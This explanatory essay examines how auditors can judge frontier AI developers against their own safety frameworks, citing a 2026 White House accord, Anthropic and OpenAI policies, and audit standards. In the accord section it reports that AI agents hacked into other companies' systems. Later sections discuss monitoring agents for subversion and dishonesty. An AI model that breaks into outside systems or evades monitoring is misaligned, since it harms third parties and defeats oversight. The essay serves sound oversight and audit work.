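# Auditing AI developers against their own safety criteria, and whether those criteria should be public

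## What an external audit measures a developer against

In an external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, an independent party judges evidence about the developer against a set of criteria and states whether the developer meets them. Audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that an outside body wrote. No comparable rules for severe AI risks are generally accepted, and in 2026 an auditor at a frontier developer mostly finds safety rules that the developer wrote for itself.

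### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document promising outside audits, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order from the same day directs the government to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

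Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The signing followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents, models that act through software tools, had hacked into other companies' systems.

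The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats it as a turn towards lighter regulation, since in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

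What the companies promised is four "layers of controls and audits". The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, holds a copy of the text, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprinted the operative wording:

1. Internal controls. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is, roughly, whether a model does what its makers want) during training and deployment. The text mentions "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
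2. An internal team, which ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the whole, receives the reports of the internal and external reviewers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

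In the third layer, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended. That check requires a statement of what was intended, and the accord does not supply one. It sets no level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous and names no safeguard (a measure that reduces risk, such as access limits, monitoring or protection of the model's files) that a company must have. Its only requirement for the quality of the controls is that they be "robust", which it does not define, so two competent auditors could look at the same controls and disagree.

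Even the rule about hacking, the most concrete item on the page, includes the word "unintended". That qualifier is reasonable, because developers test their models' hacking skills by letting them attack practice systems, and a flat ban would also prohibit those tests. But the auditor still has to ask the company which attacks it intended.

Suppose two developers monitor their agents. At the first, software reads every action an agent takes and alerts a person within five minutes if something looks wrong. At the second, an employee reads one in every thousand session logs each Friday afternoon. If both routines run as planned, an auditor can truthfully report that both companies' controls operate as intended. But if an agent at the second company broke into a stranger's server on a Saturday, nobody would look at any logs for six days, and even then the employee would very probably not read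 the log of that session.

The accord leaves the companies to fill this gap. Its signatories agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", and the text allows that lawmakers might later codify the steps. Business Standard points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

Professional auditors first noticed a different gap, the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for such rules, arguing that a credible market protects the public and stops careless firms from undercutting careful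 ones.

Both pieces come from people who sell audits and would gain from a market with entry requirements. Their complaint is still fair, but it doesn't address the problem of the missing intention, because even a fully independent and qualified auditor would have to give the Friday log-reader a passing result. Desai says in half a sentence that assessors should use defined criteria, but doesn't say who should define them.

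There were deadlines but very little content in the months after the signing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring report that it is to deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. In mid-October Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

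On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these from the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

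A company that keeps to the timetable may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards. This is not necessarily harmful, since auditors commonly spend the first weeks of a job on planning. But it encourages the company to ask the auditor for help drafting the standards, and Desai warns against a firm reviewing controls that it helped to design. The word "minimum" might mean a baseline for all six companies. If so, the White House has not said what that baseline is, and "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards.

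The December wording also changes the auditor's job. In September, an outside auditor was to assess whether controls work. By December, the companies were to hire one "to monitor model safety". The accord's first layer assigns monitoring to the company, so an auditor who took it over would be auditing their own work.

### The four parts of an audit

Every audit has a thing examined, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. For example, a restaurant owner might hire an outside food-safety auditor to inspect the cold store.

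The auditor examines the cold store and the kitchen's routine for it over the past ninety days. The criterion is that perishable food stays at or below 5°C, the limit in the US government's model food code. For evidence, the auditor takes readings with their own thermometer, checks the temperature log and asks the cooks what they do when the door has been left open. The auditor might conclude that the store met the limit on 88 days and exceeded it on two.

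Without a criterion, the auditor can still report that the store is at 9°C, but cannot tell from that measurement whether the owner has done anything wrong. If the criterion is like the accord's, and requires the store to be as cold as the owner intends, 9°C passes whenever the owner intended 9°C.

Most frontier developers are in a middle case, where they have set their own safety criteria and those criteria are specific but lax. They are like a food business whose owner has written house rules: keep the cold store below 8°C, check it twice a day, and throw out anything that has spent four hours above the limit. An auditor can count the missed checks and find the fish that should have been thrown out, even though the owner wrote the rules and 8°C is laxer than the food code. A criterion can therefore be clear enough to audit against without being strict enough to protect anybody.

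An audit's scope can also be too narrow. An auditor who inspects only a kitchen's cold store learns nothing about the mice in the pantry, and a customer who sees the certificate in the window may not realise this. Desai worries that if the agreed scope of an AI audit leaves out major risks, customers may likewise mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement.

The auditor's evidence matters as much as the criteria. Three unannounced visits support a firmer conclusion than one announced a week ahead. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the auditor's time, access and methods.

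At a frontier developer, an auditor might examine how the developer monitors agents, or the series of decisions that led to the release of one model. The evidence might be test results, system logs, internal messages, interviews and tests that the auditor runs. Each of these has a fairly obvious counterpart in a kitchen inspection, but the criteria are harder to find because the accord contains no equivalent of a food code.

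### Evaluation, compliance and adequacy

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate several activities meant to answer different questions. The accord does this too when it allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might place a model in a simulated company network and record whether it breaks out. The result is a fact about the model that an audit can use as evidence, like the thermometer reading. To reach a verdict on the developer, someone must compare the result with a rule about what the developer should do with such a model. An evaluator also could not satisfy the third layer of the accord by testing only the model, because that layer concerns the company's controls.

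The two trades also draw on different people. Desai describes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, and assurance professionals, who understand governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. She argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Her example of the two working together is a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and a company called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, an established kind of audit of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

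Auditors can check whether a developer follows its own rules (a compliance review) or whether those rules, if followed exactly, would keep risk acceptably low (an adequacy review). Suppose a developer's rule is to test, before release, how much each model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and to restrict access to any model that scores above 60 per cent.

A compliance reviewer checks whether the developer ran the test before the release date, whether it tested the version it released or an earlier, weaker one, and, if the score was 63 per cent, whether it applied the restrictions. Any failure to do what a criterion requires is a deviation.

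An adequacy reviewer can accept all of that and still object. A model that scores 59 per cent may already give dangerous help. The test may miss the hardest laboratory steps, or the restrictions may stop a curious teenager but not a patient adult. A rule that developers only have to meet by the time of release does nothing about employees or thieves who use the model earlier.

Whether a developer follows its own safety rules and whether those rules are strict enough are separate questions. A developer that narrowly misses a strict rule can still run less risk than a competitor that fully complies with weak ones.

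Compliance is easier to establish than adequacy because it depends largely on what happened and when, which auditors can often determine from documents and logs. Judging adequacy requires forecasts that experts disagree about and a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which is not purely a technical matter.

The developer's rules are the criteria in a compliance review, but in an adequacy review the reviewer examines the rules themselves and so needs criteria from another source. Without them, the reviewer can offer an expert opinion but hardly an audit conclusion. This makes compliance a sensible place to start, as long as nobody reads a clean compliance report as a finding that the models are safe.

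Either kind of review is an external audit if an independent outside party carries it out and states a conclusion measured against criteria. When a company's own staff check its controls, as in the accord's second layer, their work may be a thorough compliance review, but it is not an external audit.

Under this classification, the accord's third layer calls for a compliance review. None of the four layers expressly requires anyone to ask whether the company's intentions are good enough. A determined board committee could take up that question under its duty to oversee the controls, and a bold auditor could try to argue that the word "robust" covers it.

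### Safety frameworks as the available yardstick

The closest thing most frontier developers have to written audit criteria is a safety framework, in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what results count as dangerous and what it will do in response. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires a stated response. Anthropic published the first prominent framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law introduces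 outside audits.

Developers wrote the early frameworks to guide their own decisions and to reassure outsiders, before anyone had a settled idea of how to audit against them. An auditor who uses one as a standard needs to know whether its statements are definite enough for an outsider to determine whether the developer met them. If they are, the next question is whether they are strict enough that meeting them keeps the risk low, since the company under audit chose them. Another question is whether the public should see the criteria, or only the auditor and the developer.

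## What developers' safety criteria contain and whether an auditor can use them

The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI are about twenty pages each. Some of that text explains why the company worries about a risk, some promises a particular action, and some only expresses a hope. An auditor can measure a company only against its promises, so the auditor's first job is to find them and check how specific each one is.

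### The parts of a framework

Each framework lists the risks it covers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for four risks: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI systems that automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's table has no threshold for hacking that an auditor could use to check the White House accord's rule about unintended hacking.

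OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements, including those in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An auditor therefore has to agree with OpenAI on which document to use before looking at any evidence.

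For each risk, the developer then describes a threshold. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It can reach Critical for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, started by describing catastrophic scenarios. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of them.

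No test measures "meaningful assistance" directly, so developers use proxy evaluations. OpenAI begins with automated tests. If it wants more evidence, it adds "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group considers test scores, but its decision also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

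When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. At High for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters to an auditor because OpenAI's test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, doesn't specify whether a filter must stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests or 99.99 per cent.

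Anthropic sets out its safeguards in two columns. One summarises the company's own plans, such as keeping its protections against misuse of known weapons at least as strong as they are now. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. If an auditor found that Anthropic fell short of them, the finding would be worth reporting, but it would not show that the company had deviated from its own plans.

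Decision rules connect all this to what the company may do next. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development". That looks like the firmest rule in either company's framework, and the first real case under it arose in 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

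To judge whether OpenAI followed its rule, an auditor would first need to know whether the duty to halt began on 7 August or on 1 September. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt for a model with Critical capability and extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach it. A model for which the company "cannot rule out" Critical fits neither description exactly. The auditor would also need to know the day on which OpenAI finished specifying its Critical standard, because training after that day could be permissible. OpenAI may well have good answers to both questions, but the wording of the rule doesn't provide them.

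Governance rules set out who makes these decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, a periodic account of how dangerous the company's models are and what the company does about the danger. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". So if an auditor and Anthropic disagree about what a clause means, one of Anthropic's own employees already has the job of interpreting it. An auditor should ask for a record of those interpretations, since each one in effect adds to the criteria.

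Finally, a framework needs rules for amending it. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the board), and the company publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI promises a public changelog within 30 days of a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, so a customer could spend up to a month reading rules that the company has already replaced.

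These rules matter because the criteria change often. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor examining a whole year has to match each decision to the version in force on the day it was made.

### The numbers that stay inside the company

Developers state their thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which test score counts as a warning. OpenAI calls these cut-offs "indicative thresholds" and sets them before it runs the tests. Its account of how it measures capabilities doesn't include the figures, and the Frontier Governance Framework also mentions predetermined levels of performance without giving any. Google DeepMind's framework similarly uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level.

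Until October 2024, Anthropic specified evaluations in advance. It said it stopped because predefined tests can miss new risks and its most accurate tests change often. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Auditors therefore have different jobs at the two companies. At OpenAI, the auditor can ask for the cut-off, check when the company set it, and compare it with the model's score. If the cut-off was 60 on Monday, the model scored 65 on Tuesday, and the cut-off was 70 on Wednesday, the auditor can report that the company raised the cut-off above the model's score. At Anthropic, there may be no such number, and the auditor has to assess an argument. An argument can be better evidence than a score, especially where the test is poor, but the company can write it after seeing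 the results.

xAI went the other way and printed its numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Any competent auditor could check both. But a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would pass, which makes the rule about as protective as a cold store set to 15°C.

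Other parts of the criteria also stay internal. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of a longer document that the company keeps for the EU's code of practice, and it refers to an incident response plan that the published text does not include. Anthropic gives its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and removes some material for everyone else. An auditor who works only from the public documents will therefore miss rules that a developer's staff are supposed to follow.

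### Facts, judgements and aims

A clause in a developer's safety criteria can commit the company to a fact that an auditor can check, such as a date or a signature. It can require a judgement, in which case the auditor can review how the company reached its answer but can't supply a correct answer in its place. Or it can state an aim that nothing the company does would clearly violate. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star".

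| Clause | Kind | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Fact | Compare the publication dates |
| Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Fact | Check the access list |
| OpenAI assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months | Fact | Ask for the last two assessments |
| OpenAI deploys a High model only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judgement | Review who decided, on what evidence, and whether the reasoning holds |
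| Anthropic explains why benefits justify the risks of its models | Judgement | Confirm that the explanation exists, then look for gaps in it |
| Anthropic expects broadly to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk | Aim | Report what the company does, without a finding |

Many clauses mix facts, judgements and aims. For example, if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if it publicly acknowledges the change, assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's. The first condition is a matter of fact. The other two are judgements, and the comparison depends on information about a competitor that OpenAI may not have. OpenAI's stated purpose, to avoid a race to the bottom, is an aim. An auditor would do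 best to report on each part of such a clause separately, because in a single verdict the public acknowledgement would obscure the weak parts.

A safety criterion can include a measurable number and still state only an aim. OpenAI's August post on pacing, which describes how the company monitors agents in training, gives a figure of 30 minutes twice. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds concerning activity. Staff who receive a top-priority alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false are "expected to pause the activity". An auditor can measure both delays from the logs. But if an alert takes 45 minutes, OpenAI has only missed a target, whereas an agent still running 45 minutes after an unresolved top-priority alert is at least arguably a deviation.

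It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule is a criterion, because it appeared in a blog post and OpenAI described it as its current implementation. OpenAI said in the same post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added another checkable requirement, a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Until such rules are all in one place, the auditor and the company should agree on a list of the documents that count before the audit begins. Otherwise the company can choose which posts to treat as policy based on how they make it look.

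Some clauses are checkable but hard to break. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Report, or else to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. This usefully turns a description into a rule, but if the company drops a safeguard and reports the change in its next Risk Report, it has probably complied. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. An auditor would therefore be useful for catching changes that the company did not report.

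Precise rules do turn small lapses into violations. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) reviews the policy's first year and lists several lapses that it found itself. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations to provide the safety margin the policy called for, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

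Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, extended the interval to six months and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. I would not be surprised if most auditors agreed that the three days posed minimal risk. But because the rule was precise, the missing safety margin showed that the company had promised something it did not know how to do, and an audit should reveal problems of that kind.

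Developers can also write claims with testing in mind. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let several outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim, so it is much easier to test than one that uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize". Somebody still has to define subversion, and finding no attempts is weak evidence if the logs cover only part of what the models did.

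### What auditors require of criteria

Professional auditors have rules for deciding whether criteria are good enough to use. The most widely applicable are in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued the present version in 2013. It asks for five qualities:

- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that helps the report's users make decisions.
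- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they lead to information free from bias.
- Understandability: the users can understand the resulting information.

The criteria must also be available to the report's users. Publishing them is one way to do this, and setting them out in the report is another. If only some users have access to the criteria, such as the parties to a contract, the report can be meant for those users alone. If an auditor concludes that a model stayed below OpenAI's hidden cut-off, a reader who can't find out what the cut-off was learns only that the model's result was below an unknown number.

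An auditor should settle whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the job. ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a precondition, even when the auditor offers a lower level of assurance. This is sensible, because if a rule is so vague that two auditors would reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, expressing less confidence doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Under ISAE 3000, an organisation may write its own criteria, but the auditor then has more work to do to establish that they are suitable. Auditors can presume that criteria from a law, or from a recognised expert body with an open process, are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. They cannot presume this of criteria written for a particular engagement, which are unsuitable if they would produce a report that misleads its users. Under the standard, it is also desirable for the users, or whoever commissions the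 audit, to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purpose. Without that acknowledgement, the auditor may have to examine the criteria more closely and explain more about them in the report.

A bank that hires an auditor to check a supplier against agreed terms can read those terms and accept them. But the users of an audit at a frontier developer include people who might die in an epidemic, and nobody can ask them to sign an acknowledgement. A regulator or a panel of outside experts might sign on their behalf. Failing that, the auditor has to ask whether the report would mislead an ordinary reader, as one headed "safety audit" could easily do if it covered only publication dates and access lists.

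Anthropic already commissions a narrower review about once a year, in which a third party assesses whether the company kept the main procedural commitments of its policy, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Most of the facts in the table above would pass the five tests for a review with that purpose, but would fail on completeness if used as criteria for whether Anthropic's models are safe.

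### A twofold acceleration of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can be missing from a clause that looks exact. The worry behind it is that AI systems could improve AI so quickly that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. The threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic sets two conditions:

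1. The company observes or expects AI capabilities overall to advance at double the rate, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

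Anthropic explains in a footnote what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years' progress, which is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, because progress depends on more than their work.

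In the February version, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which gave the auditor a dated baseline. The July version has no dates. Its baseline is the fastest "extended progress" across at least three generations of models, without a significant contribution from AI to the research, but Anthropic does not say which generations those are or how fast progress was. It also doesn't name a measure of overall capability. The choice of measure can determine the answer, because a benchmark that stops at 100 per cent will show progress slowing as models approach the top, regardless of how fast their capabilities are improving.

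It is unclear how long the doubling has to last, since the three generations in the footnote describe only the baseline. An auditor might measure over twelve months, because the definition refers to progress in one year. But Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubled rate, so an expectation based on two fast months could be enough.

Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period, which puts the threshold at 20. Three auditors could disagree about whether the rate has doubled without any of them misreading the clause. One looks at the last twelve months, when the index rose by 21 points, and reports that the rate has doubled. Another averages the last two years, gets 16 points a year, and reports that it hasn't. The third also uses the two-year average, but believes that AI tools were already helping researchers near the end of the baseline period.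 She leaves out those years, gets a baseline of 8, and reports that the rate has exactly doubled.

Anthropic does the measuring itself. Its policy requires it to discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. For the second condition, the company has to separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and more computing power. Nobody can rerun the year without AI tools, so even an auditor with full access would be reviewing an estimate.

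In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, which concerned the ability to automate the work of entry-level researchers. But it added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had made this point before, in the system cards published with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic introduced the twofold test later that month, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, admitting in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

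The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools keep progress from slowing but don't speed it up. In one example, progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 4, perhaps because of a chip shortage, but AI tools kept it at 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement and the trend here might simply continue. The choice is defensible, and the company was right to write it down, but the original clause had left open a question that could have changed the result.

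The clause does well on relevance, one of the five tests, because nearly everyone would want to know if a company had set off runaway improvement. A technical reader can now understand it, but it needed the April clarification because some readers could have thought it was about productivity. It is incomplete because it lacks a measure, a baseline figure and a period, and it is unreliable, as the three auditors show. Its neutrality is also doubtful, because the company chooses all three and has an interest in the result.

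Anthropic has a considerable interest in whether a model crosses the threshold. Its policy calls a model that does "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. But the automatic requirement depends on a decision that outsiders can hardly check, so Anthropic largely decides when it applies.

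OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is more definite in some respects. One way to cross it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, and its example of the shortened time is four weeks. An auditor would still need to know how to recognise an equally large step between two later models.

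Anthropic could make its clause much easier to audit without changing the level of danger it is meant to detect. It could name an index, state the baseline rate as a number, specify the months over which it measures, and give the auditor this method in writing before anyone knows the result. Critics might dislike the index, but two auditors would get the same figure from it. How much of the acceleration is due to AI would remain a judgement, and the auditor should label it as one.

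### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Accountants have dealt with self-chosen criteria before. When companies began outsourcing work such as payroll, their financial auditors needed to know whether the outside firms had reliable controls. A payroll firm with 500 clients could not accommodate a separate examination by each client's auditor. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), under which one auditor could examine the firm and write a report for all of the clients' auditors to use.

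The service company usually wrote its own control objectives, such as allowing only authorised staff to change pay rates. The auditor had to be satisfied that the objectives were reasonable in the circumstances and consistent with the company's contracts. A Type I report covered the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covered whether the controls had worked over a period, usually at least six months.

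This worked reasonably well for payroll, because the readers were other auditors, who knew what could go wrong in a set of accounts and would notice if an important objective was missing. But data centres and internet software companies began using SAS 70 reports to reassure customers about security, and some advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although the standard offered no certification. One data centre might have objectives for encryption, backups and staff access, and another only for locks and fire alarms. Both could obtain a clean report, and a customer who saw only the label could not tell them apart.

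The AICPA replaced SAS 70 for these reports in 2011 and split them by subject. SOC 1 reports cover controls that matter to clients' financial accounts. Service companies still write their own control objectives for SOC 1, but management must now also make a written assertion about its controls. SOC 2 reports use criteria written by the AICPA for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report must cover security, and the other four subjects are optional. The AICPA's "common criteria" for security cover matters such as risk assessment, system access, monitoring and change control.

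This fixed the worst problem, because a data centre that wants a SOC 2 report can't leave access control out of its objectives. If it has no working way to remove former employees' accounts, the auditor can report that. Customers can also compare companies under the same headings.

The company still decides a good deal, though. It sets the boundary of the system under examination, chooses whether to include the optional subjects, and designs its own controls. The common criteria require it to restrict access, for example, but don't prescribe how. The auditor also judges the controls partly by whether they achieve the company's commitments to its customers, so a company that promises little is held to a lower standard. Salespeople also continued to speak of certification, now calling it "SOC 2 certification".

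Frontier developers already use these reports. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits among the checks on its security controls, which protect its model files and other assets. A clean report is some evidence that a thief would have trouble copying Astra. It is not evidence that OpenAI was right to train or release the model, because none of the common criteria covers how much help a model may give someone building a weapon.

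Safety frameworks still resemble SAS 70 audits, in that each company chooses its own objectives and the public sees mostly the label. Common criteria could at least prevent a developer from leaving out hacking, or from describing a threshold without saying how it will measure it. The AICPA had an easier task because by 2011 security specialists broadly agreed that a company should control passwords, keep backups and log who enters a system. There is no such agreement yet on the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so common criteria for frontier developers would probably have to begin with the topics a framework must cover and leave many of the numbers to the companies.

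## How an audit against a developer's own criteria is carried out

Once an auditor has accepted a developer's criteria as usable, the auditor checks whether the developer met them. The work starts with agreeing which rules applied in which months and ends with a written report. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no practical guidance on how to do this at a frontier developer, so they wrote *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, which divides the work into six choices, giving a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each.

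| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also records of its procedures, and staff interviews | Also direct observation of the work, and technical data |
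| Yardstick | The framework as written | A light set of checkable controls | A detailed set of checkable controls |
| Publication | A statement that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties | A summary, with details for selected parties |
| Response to failures | No delay to any work | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, for more key areas |
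| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company can combine options from different columns, and Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage a minimalist or more ambitious version for their first review. But outsiders would learn almost nothing from a review that took every option from the minimalist column.

A hypothetical developer's framework requires a documented safety review before each release decision. The developer made 40 release decisions in 2026, four of them without a review. A minimalist reviewer would read the organisation chart and some board minutes, find that the developer has a safety committee, and miss the four unreviewed decisions.

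### Fixing the version, the period and the scope

The auditor first lists every version of the framework that was in force during the year, with its dates. Suppose the developer's rule demanded a review before release until 30 June, and from 1 July let staff finish the review up to a week afterwards. A model that went out on 20 June with a review dated 24 June is a deviation. The same delay in July is not. An auditor who applied the July text to the whole year would miss the June case, and one who applied the old text throughout would accuse the developer of breaking a rule it had already dropped. (To keep the example simple, the stricter rule applies all year from here on.)

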